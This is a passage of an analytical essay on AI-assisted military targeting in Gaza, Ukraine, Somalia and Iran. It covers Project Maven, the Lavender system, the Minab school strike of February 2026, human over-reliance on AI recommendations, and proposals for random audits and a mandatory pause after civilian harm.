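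In either setting, a default label such as "assumed enemy" can make later evidence look like confirmation. Staff can also mistake a colleague's entry for a sensor reading when both appear on the same screen, as happened with the "F-14" label on the Vincennes. Software could reduce that confusion by showing where each label came from and when someone last checked it.

A targeting system could also log which images and sources an officer opened before approving a strike. Fogarty's team reconstructed many operators' actions second by second, but Aegis had not kept the data needed to do this for the consoles of Rogers and his two senior advisers. With such a log, investigators would know whether anyone had looked at the evidence, and commanders could find out before an accident how often their staff approved targets without opening it.

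## The combat record: Gaza, Ukraine, Somalia and Iran

No army appears to have published a log of what its officers looked at before approving targets in a war. The dispute over how carefully Israel checked targets in Gaza therefore rests on interviews and official denials. In Somalia, outside researchers have counted strikes and deaths but do not know which strikes involved AI. The US military has released figures on the speed and size of its 2026 campaign against Iran, but very little on how often its strikes hit the wrong target.

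### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel bombed Gaza using a database of targets that it had compiled over years, but it soon ran low on targets. According to a Washington Post investigation that NZ Herald republished, the army kept up its pace with software called the Gospel, which could quickly generate hundreds more. Another program, Lavender, proposed people to attack.

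Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the same investigation, factors that could raise a score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and appearing in Hamas files. Frequent moves may be a useful sign in peacetime, but that sign loses most of its value once bombing has driven most families from their homes, unless someone adjusts the software.

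In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in +972 Magazine after speaking to six Israeli intelligence officers, as Common Dreams reported. Early in the war, according to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Abraham reported an error rate of 10 per cent, and the army replied that the output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

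At 20 seconds each, one officer can check 1,000 names in under six hours, while half-hour checks would take 500 hours. If 100 of the names are wrong, the short check removes any women among them but leaves every man the software has mistaken for a militant. The army's reply does not contradict this allegation, since an officer who glances at a name and authorises the strike has made the key decision without verifying that the target is a militant.

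In a footnote to their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing the Post's 2024 reporting. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Both accounts could be true. If a commander has decided in advance that a certain score is enough, the officer on duty may have little to do except confirm the score. The Jerusalem Post also mentions a debate among senior Israeli officers, which the Post uncovered, about whether the recommendations got enough scrutiny. Most likely, practice varied, and some officers checked very little in the early weeks.

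Some of the deaths may have had nothing to do with mistaken identity, so even a perfect check of every name would not have prevented them. People familiar with the army's practices told the Post that Israel had greatly raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept. Some of them thought automation had made this change possible by making it easy to generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants, according to All Israel News. This is the danger Shereshevsky described, in which an army attacks more people because it can find more of them.

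### Shared maps and jammed drones in Ukraine

Ukraine uses battle-management systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine sensor data and recommend actions. Kahn and colleagues describe these functions but give no figures for the time saved. Most of the saving probably comes from passing information between units faster. Suppose a drone crew needs ten minutes to pass a sighting to a gun battery by radio through two headquarters, but only one minute to put it on a map the battery can also see. Cutting those nine minutes removes little checking, unless someone at one of the headquarters used to notice when a reported position belonged to a friendly unit.

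Many Ukrainian drones are semi-autonomous, which usually means that a person chooses the target and software helps the drone reach it. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk told Livingstone that automatic targeting misses many camouflaged targets, which gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep a person choosing targets.

Leaving the final decision to a pilot is a weaker safeguard when the enemy is jamming the radio link. White noted that some drones then finish the attack by themselves. If a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses contact 500 metres from its target, it flies for another 25 seconds, and nobody can call it off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The pilot's decision is then based on information that is 25 seconds old at impact. In most cases this is a small risk compared with that of a target list based on a record several years old.

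### Somalia before and after Maven

The longest record concerns a much earlier form of AI. In December 2017 the Pentagon introduced Project Maven's first image-recognition models at Baledogle, a base in Somalia where US special forces were stationed, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared civilian harm before and after that date using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. Airwars published the study with the news site The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures. The third row of the table is deaths divided by strikes.

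| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If civilian deaths per strike had stayed the same, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the higher toll per strike.

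The change in the last row is uncertain because it is based on roughly nine harmful strikes before Maven and a little over 30 afterwards. With numbers this small, a change of that size would appear by chance about one time in four even if the risk had stayed the same.

In The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) names other causes besides the software, though the title invites readers to blame it. The main one is a change in the rules. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

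Strikes increased before Maven arrived, fell when a later government restored limits, and rose again when those limits were lifted, as would be expected if the looser rules caused the rise. In *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), Amnesty International found that strikes were infrequent until March 2017 and then increased dramatically. The United States launched 63 in 2019 but only 51 in the four years of Joe Biden's presidency, according to figures in Common Dreams. After Trump returned and lifted the restrictions, the total for 2025 alone was 124, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). Maven was spreading through the US military during the Biden years, so the software cannot easily explain why strikes became rarer.

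The rules therefore explain the number of strikes well. They could also explain the higher toll per strike, because officers no longer had to be nearly certain that civilians were safe. But Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* uses Airwars data to report that civilian deaths and injuries dropped significantly from 2020, when Trump was still in office. Neither the rules nor the software alone can account for that drop.

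The dividing date also makes it hard to separate the two causes, because the "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules. A better comparison would treat March to December 2017, when the looser rules applied but Maven was not yet in use, as a separate period. If civilian deaths per strike rose during those months, the software could not have caused that rise.

Changes in the records are a further problem. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so different people collected the data for part of the "after" period. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, though this warning concerns the 2023 figures. The official count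 is hardly more reliable. By early 2020, US Africa Command had admitted killing only two civilians in more than a decade (The Intercept (2020)). They were a woman and a child killed in a strike that the command had at first denied killed any civilians (The Intercept (2019)).

Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The study does not show that Maven increased harm either, because the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used the software. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. But their developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they may have worked better there.

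One case from Syria shows more about checking than the totals do. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in deciding that it was a threat, which the commander had very little time to check.

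Outsiders can investigate such cases only if the military discloses that AI was involved. It disclosed this for a set of strikes in Iraq, and a later Pentagon review admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military now discloses less about its strikes in Somalia. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, and it had counted at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the start of December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

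### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan gives these figures in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* and credits AI, especially the Maven Smart System, with much of the campaign's speed.

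A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Over the next 37 days the average was about 324 a day, or one every four and a half minutes. Air forces normally plan the opening strikes of a war well in advance, so the first day's total probably depended more on preparation and the number of available aircraft and missiles than on how fast staff made decisions that day. The later strikes are better evidence of what the software contributed, although many of those targets may also have come from prewar lists.

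Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. In the part of his 11 March briefing quoted by the Arms Control Association, "seconds" refers to sifting through data. He said leaders could then make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which summarizes Boyd's theory. Kahn and colleagues describe a smaller overall gain, with information reaching senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

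How much this speed mattered depends on the target. A crew can drive a missile launcher away within minutes of firing, so saving hours between a sighting and a strike may decide whether the strike hits anything, but a factory can't move. In the White House's count of 8 April, the 13,000 targets included 1,450 in Iran's industrial base, as well as more than 2,000 for command and control and 1,500 for air defence. A half-hour check on a factory would rarely have meant losing the chance to strike it. Checking all 1,450 industrial targets would have taken analysts 725 hours, or about six days' work for ten people on 12-hour shifts.

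Warnings to aircrews are the best example of useful speed in this war. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour travels about 170 to 250 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, but only about 400 metres in three seconds. Under the old system, a crew might have flown over a missile battery before hearing that it was there.

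Checking each warning first would also make little sense, because the crew may die if a true warning arrives late, whereas a false one only sends them on an unnecessary detour. Too many false warnings would still do harm, because crews would start to ignore them. For target recommendations, errors are worse than delays, because a false recommendation can kill people and a late one often means only a missed opportunity. Conley's figures are therefore good evidence for automating warnings, but they do not show that staff should approve strikes faster.

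### What Claude did within Maven

Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. The Washington Institute describes Claude as a reasoning layer on top of the platform's data. Anduril's Lattice combined information from sensors.

According to the Arms Control Association, a commander could ask the combined system to list all targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

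Ranking targets by importance takes more judgment than marking a truck in an image. The order depends on what the war is supposed to achieve, so a staff that works down the list without changing it accepts the aims implied by the model's ranking. Reading damage reports is also part of assessment, the fifth step in the Army's definition of decision dominance. If a report wrongly describes an empty building as a destroyed command post, the next list will be based on that error, and the staff would need evidence from outside the platform to notice it.

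None of this shows how much officers in the Iran war relied on Claude. The capabilities are public, but there is no public record of how often officers accepted or changed a ranking. The Pentagon has since recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over Anthropic's role.

### What the speed achieved

Cooper claimed that the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. About a month into the war, US sources told Reuters that a third of Iran's missile arsenal was gone and that another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried. But *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) puts the prewar arsenal at between 2,500 and 6,000 missiles. Even if Iran could use none of the missiles in that second third, it still had between about 830 and 2,000 left, and American planners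 could not be sure which figure was closer.

The fighting did not end after 40 days. The two governments reached a preliminary peace deal in June, but by the end of the month they were exchanging fire again and Iran was accusing the United States of breaking the deal, according to The Straits Times' *Iran says US violated peace deal, as both sides trade fire* (2026). In mid-July, the United States was bombing Iran at the heaviest rate since the war began (McIntyre, *US is bombing Iran at the heaviest rate*, 2026).

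Later that month, Cooper recommended stopping the strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) shows that the exhausted target list was for this two-week campaign. A later Newsweek analysis, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), is too broad in reporting him as saying that the list of designated targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted". Cooper said that 20 per cent of the targets identified for Epic Fury remained. If the 13,000 targets already struck were the other 80 per cent, more than 3,000 were left.

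The corrected version is still awkward for advocates of speed, because by the end of August the time needed to find a target no longer limited the campaign. Cooper thought the Hormuz strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but he saw no purpose in continuing them unless Trump decided to resume the wider war, a decision faster software could not make. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was also warning about a shortage of interceptors, the missiles that protect American forces and their allies from attack. At the end of August, senior commanders warned that the long campaign was straining troops, ships and weapons stocks (Ynet's *Too much, for too long* (2026)).

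The war was still unresolved on 4 December 2026. Iran insisted on seven conditions for reopening the strait, and more tankers had come under attack. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and had redirected at least 163 vessels. American forces had destroyed two Iranian mine-laying drones within a week and had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

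These events are a difficult test for the theory that the slower side becomes confused and collapses. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American forces then hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. Nine months later, Khamenei's son leads the country and Iran is still fighting. Small units with drones and mines may need little direction from above, and Iran has shifted the contest to shipping, where a few attacks can deter many tankers. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected this kind of response from an enemy that cannot match an AI.

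### Did leaders confuse pace with victory?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and these systems do not address whether more strikes will win the war. He also warned that officers have very little time to review each target, and that a single design flaw can cause outsized problems when so much work depends on one machine.

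The White House's habit of reporting progress in thousands of targets supports Feldstein's charge. Cooper's behaviour supports it less, because although he praised the speed of AI in March, he defined success as a loss of Iranian capability and recognised in July that further strikes would achieve little. The political leaders who kept declaring the war won probably confused pace with victory, if anyone did.

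AI may also have had little to do with the failure. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power "failed yet again", even with AI's help. If bombing alone seldom forces a government to give in, a slower campaign would have failed too, perhaps with more American aircraft lost. The title of O'Connor's article therefore goes too far, since former officials told him that the systems had largely worked as programmed. The war does show that a very large advantage in targeting speed was not enough to produce a settlement.

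### Why counting strikes does not measure good decisions

Suppose one headquarters strikes 1,000 targets and has identified 900 of them correctly, while another strikes 700 and has identified 690 correctly. The first looks better by number of strikes. But if each correctly identified target earns one point and each misidentified one loses three, as in the earlier example of the two staffs, the first scores 600 and the second 660. A count of strikes also omits the targets that officers rightly refused to strike, even though refusing is sometimes a staff's best decision.

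American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran, but that total does not show how many strikes were mistaken. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 mistaken strikes, and 5 per cent would mean 650. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military target, but journalists documented damage to civilian sites, including the school in Minab.

Even an accurate list of errors would not show which decisions were bad, because a good decision can turn out badly. An officer who acts on sound evidence that is right 95 per cent of the time will still be wrong, on average, in one strike out of 20. Another officer may check nothing and still hit a weapons store. To judge either decision, a reviewer has to know what evidence the officer had, what other evidence was available and how long it would have taken to get.

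Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decided. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing practice can produce the same errors faster.

The Pentagon could conduct such a review on a random sample of 300 of the 13,000 strikes, using analysts who had not worked on the original targeting and who would look for new evidence about each site. At half a day per strike, ten analysts would need 15 working days. If they found no errors, the Pentagon could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent. A second sample, of recommendations that officers had rejected, would show whether they were also turning down sound targets.

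## The Minab school strike of February 2026

No such review of the Iran campaign is public, but journalists and investigators have reconstructed one mistaken strike in unusual detail. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and an American database still listed it as a military facility. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind the strike comes from unnamed officials.

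### The dead and the missiles

The most careful count is 157 to 168 dead. According to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the conflict research group that made the count used open sources to name 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165.

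Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which news organisations have reported in two ways. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports 168 people killed, most of them children. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports 168 children and 14 adults killed. The first version is more likely, because the second would mean 45 more dead children than Airwars could name after months of searching.

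Strong evidence indicates that the United States fired the missile, although President Trump at first suggested that Iran or another country had. Video of the attack appears to show a Tomahawk, and Bowman and colleagues point out that the United States is the only country in the war that uses them. A preliminary US assessment in March found the United States at fault. Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), but the government has not formally accepted responsibility.

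The UN mission also concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", AP reports, rejecting the idea that a missile aimed at the base next door had gone astray. This means the missiles went where the staff had sent them, so more accurate missiles would not have saved anyone. It does not mean that the officers knew children were inside.

The mission still found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. News reports differ on whether the crime was an indiscriminate attack or an attack on a civilian object. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), written for Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission had satellite images, photographs and interviews, but the United States did not answer its requests for information. The mission could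 therefore judge what the building looked like much better than it could judge what American commanders knew.

### Ten years of missed corrections

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a play area in Google Earth images from 2017. The school also had a public website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

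The military record did not change, although several groups of people could have corrected it.

| What went wrong | Who could have caught it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The site became a school, but the database still listed a military facility | Analysts who looked at the images | Public satellite images for the site, officials' accounts for the database |
| An analyst's 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | The managers of the tool and the database | Press accounts of the investigation |
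| Repeated reviews left the record as it was | The reviewers | Press accounts of the investigation |
| Officers set the coordinates from old data | Central Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency | People briefed on the preliminary inquiry |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | The commanders | Three anonymous sources |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendation too much | The targeting staff | Anonymous people involved in the internal review |
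| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | The specialists, had anyone involved them | Anonymous people involved in the internal review |

Outsiders can check only the changes to the site for themselves. The Pentagon could confirm or refute the other claims by publishing its inquiry.

In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The check itself worked, but the people choosing targets never saw the note. An army with careful analysts and good images can still bomb the wrong building if the findings go into a system that its planners do not use.

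The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence was at least three years old and the play area two. The images should therefore have shown signs of a school, so their age does not fully explain the error. A reviewer who already believes that a building belongs to a naval base may take a walled yard for part of the base, while someone who had not seen the label might have questioned the play area.

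The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. A more automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The problem extends beyond Iran. Some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s.

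Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, blamed both the software and the neglect of targeting as a profession. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined for two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Tenet had complained about similar neglect of databases after the Belgrade bombing in 1999. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both MIDB and MARS, responded to Bloomberg's questions by saying its analysts were thorough.

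The strikes also hit a clinic on the same base. New walls cut it off from the other buildings in 2022, according to the Post, or around 2024, according to Bowman and colleagues. It opened in 2025, and local media covered the ceremony, where the head of the IRGC cut the ribbon. If someone had copied the 2019 note into MIDB, planners would have known about the school but not about the clinic. To protect both, someone would have had to check the site again shortly before the attack.

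### The warnings and the last review

In July, CNN reported that commanders had been told about the problem before the war. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, writes that the platform staff used to prepare targets contained alerts that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about the report.

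If CNN's sources are right, this was the most serious failure, because a safeguard built to catch this kind of error worked and people failed to act on it. Their account would also support the UN mission's finding of recklessness, which is hard to establish without knowing what commanders had seen.

However, "bypassed" could cover different kinds of conduct. Ignoring the alerts would be hard to excuse if only a few targets had them, but if most of the list did, officers may have stopped paying attention, and analysts may not have had time to re-examine everything. Even then, the commanders could have struck the targets with recent intelligence on the first day and held back the others. Waiting has a drawback, because crews and equipment leave a base once a war has started, but the buildings would still have been there a week later.

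It is also unclear whether anyone vetted the target. Vetting is optional in American doctrine, and The Decoder reports only that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but that opinion about good practice is not evidence that the Minab target was vetted. Vetting might not have helped, because vetters who consulted only MIDB would have found the site listed as a military facility.

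Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff normally recheck fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare new and old satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has disclosed whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A weakness of this procedure is that the comparison most likely to reveal a new wall happens only after someone becomes suspicious. Running it on every fixed target would mostly take computer time, though people would have to review whatever it flagged.

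Civilian-harm specialists might have suspected that the record was wrong. They help confirm that targets are military and compile lists of schools and other places that forces must not strike. According to Bloomberg, these specialists did not assess the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that a few positions came back during the Iran operations. At half an hour per target, ten people on 12-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in just over four days, while one person would need six weeks without a day off. But restoring the team would not have guaranteed a correction, because the record had stayed wrong even before the cuts, although the Pentagon had formally set up its civilian-harm programme in 2022.

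### Would a slower process have caught the error?

More time with the same database would probably not have helped. Haste in February 2026 cannot be the whole explanation, because the record had been wrong for about ten years and several reviews had failed to correct it. With another month, a staff that relied on MIDB could have checked the target more carefully and still confirmed it, much as the reviewers did in the Belgrade case.

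Extra time would have helped if someone had used it to check other evidence. A web search or a look at a current commercial image would have taken minutes. The delay would have done little harm, because the planners had known about the site for years and it was not going to move.

Speed still mattered because it affected whether anyone followed up the warnings. The alerts showed which records needed outside confirmation, though not that the building was a school. A slower process might have caught the error if it had obliged someone to act on the alerts. For example, an army could forbid strikes on fixed targets whose records are more than a year old until someone has confirmed the records from a source outside the database. This rule would have delayed the Minab strike however fast the campaign moved. It would also have removed many genuine targets from the first day's list, since CNN's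 sources described the intelligence behind the list as generally old.

Commanders might object that a massive first day of strikes protects their own forces by destroying air defences and missiles before the enemy can use them. This is a good reason to strike radars and launchers quickly, but a weaker one for striking every building in a compound beside a school on the same morning.

### How much did AI contribute?

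Albergotti reported in Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign said that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas analysts had probably put the Minab base on a list long before the war. On this account, AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because software can compare images and search public information on a scale that people cannot.

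In September, Bloomberg published a report based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Maven had included the school's site among its recommended targets for the first day. According to EconoTimes' summary of the report in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes.

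Both accounts say that people left a false record in the database. Bloomberg's sources add that software then put the site forward and other people accepted it too readily. The accounts disagree about whether AI had much to do with fixed targets. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they had taken part in the review, while Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike. But anonymous sources on either side could have had reasons to shift the blame. An officer who approved the target might want to blame the software, and anyone responsible for Maven might prefer to blame a database from the 1980s.

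The school might have been hit even without Maven. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit 12 other structures in the IRGC compound. Planners who meant to destroy the base, and whose records showed the school as part of it, would probably have targeted the school without any software. In 1999 an officer working from three maps made the same kind of mistake, which led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

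AI could still have contributed in less visible ways. It may have lengthened the first day's target list to include sites that a smaller staff would have left for later. It may also have removed some informal checking. Somebody who spends hours compiling a list by hand has to read each entry at least once and may notice something wrong, whereas software can produce the list in minutes without anyone having to read the entries.

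The argument that AI would have avoided the mistake applies only to software that examines fresh evidence. Maven apparently did not do this, or did not do it well enough. Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform. According to The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used by civilians. The military has also added more open-source information.

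These changes are useful because they bring in evidence from outside the database, but Maven still cannot correct the official record. If it flags a school, someone has to make sure the correction reaches MIDB, or the next planner who uses a different tool will find the old entry. The analyst's note disappeared this way in 2019.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, not the inquiry's findings, but he is very likely right, since even Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. Human approval would not, however, show that anyone had verified the target.

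Investigators might learn much more from Maven's logs, if they exist, including where the site ranked and whether the alert about old intelligence appeared beside the recommendation.

### Checking after the strike

An official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site of the school, and a source told CNN that officials knew within days how the error had happened. What they did with this knowledge is disputed.

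American forces normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. Analysts completed these for Minab within a week. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July, and they called the omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

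Another US official told Cohen that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at once, but one of the original sources said they could have. The official had a reasonable point about independence, because DIA analysts would have been examining an error by their own agency, which runs the target database and reportedly supplied the old data.

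But a technical review does not have to assign blame, and its warnings could have reached other planners within weeks. The investigation was slower and more secret. The general submitted a report in April to Central Command, which kept it for further examination. The command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had said in interviews, although American forces were still striking Iran and could have used the information.

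Larry Lewis's warning about checking the answer afterwards applies here, because a staff that never learns of its errors will see no reason to change its methods. The first two stages were complete by the end of the first week, and at the campaign's average pace, American forces would have hit roughly 10,000 of their 13,000 targets after that. If other targets had equally old records, a prompt review could have protected people during most of the campaign.

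The changes to Maven show that the military learned something from Minab. Accounts of them do not include dates, so it is hard to tell whether the changes came before the heavy bombing in July.

A review of well-known strikes would also miss most errors of this kind. Minab became known because the missiles killed more than a hundred children and left fragments that could be photographed. If an outdated record leads to a strike on an abandoned warehouse, nobody is likely to complain, even though the database has the same fault. Only a random sample of strikes would reveal such cases.

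Officials may have had political reasons to avoid a thorough assessment. In 2025 a third-stage DIA review found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, which contradicted Trump. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that Pentagon leaders did not want a repeat. This is one person's interpretation, but what happened to Kruse would have given analysts reason to be cautious about volunteering bad news.

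Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth asking him to provide a release date by the 26th. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released anything by early December.

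### A mandatory pause

Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The idea comes from software engineering, where some teams agree on an "error budget" for a service. If the service fails more often than the budget allows, they release nothing new until they have found and fixed the problem. Hudson wants Congress to require three things whenever there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm:

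1. The military temporarily stops using the relevant AI system in comparable missions.
2. Independent reviewers examine the data and the approval process.
3. The government explains the system's role in public.

The law of war already requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab was a failure to take such precautions. But these duties apply to a particular attack, whereas Hudson's rule would apply to later attacks that use the same system. A House committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports target selection, but does not include an automatic pause.

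An automatic rule would take the decision to stop away from the commanders under the most pressure to continue. It could have taken effect in early March, with most of the campaign's targets still to come. As Hudson words it, though, the rule might stop the wrong thing. If Central Command had switched off Maven, its staff would have gone back to several older tools and the same database, and found it harder to look up other evidence.

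A pause that addressed the cause would have suspended strikes on fixed targets with old records, whichever tool had proposed them. Commanders could have accepted this more easily because they could still have attacked missile launchers and warned aircrews.

Deciding when to trigger a pause is also difficult. An enemy could invent or exaggerate civilian deaths to cause one, so someone outside the chain of command would have to judge the evidence quickly. Commanders who expect to lose a valuable tool will also be slower to admit harm. Limiting the pause to a short, fixed period would reduce both problems. In 72 hours a staff could find out whether other targets had the same fault, and at the campaign's later average of 324 targets a day, even a complete halt would have delayed fewer than 1,000 strikes. The independent review could continue after strikes resumed, as long as targets with old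 records were checked before anyone attacked them.
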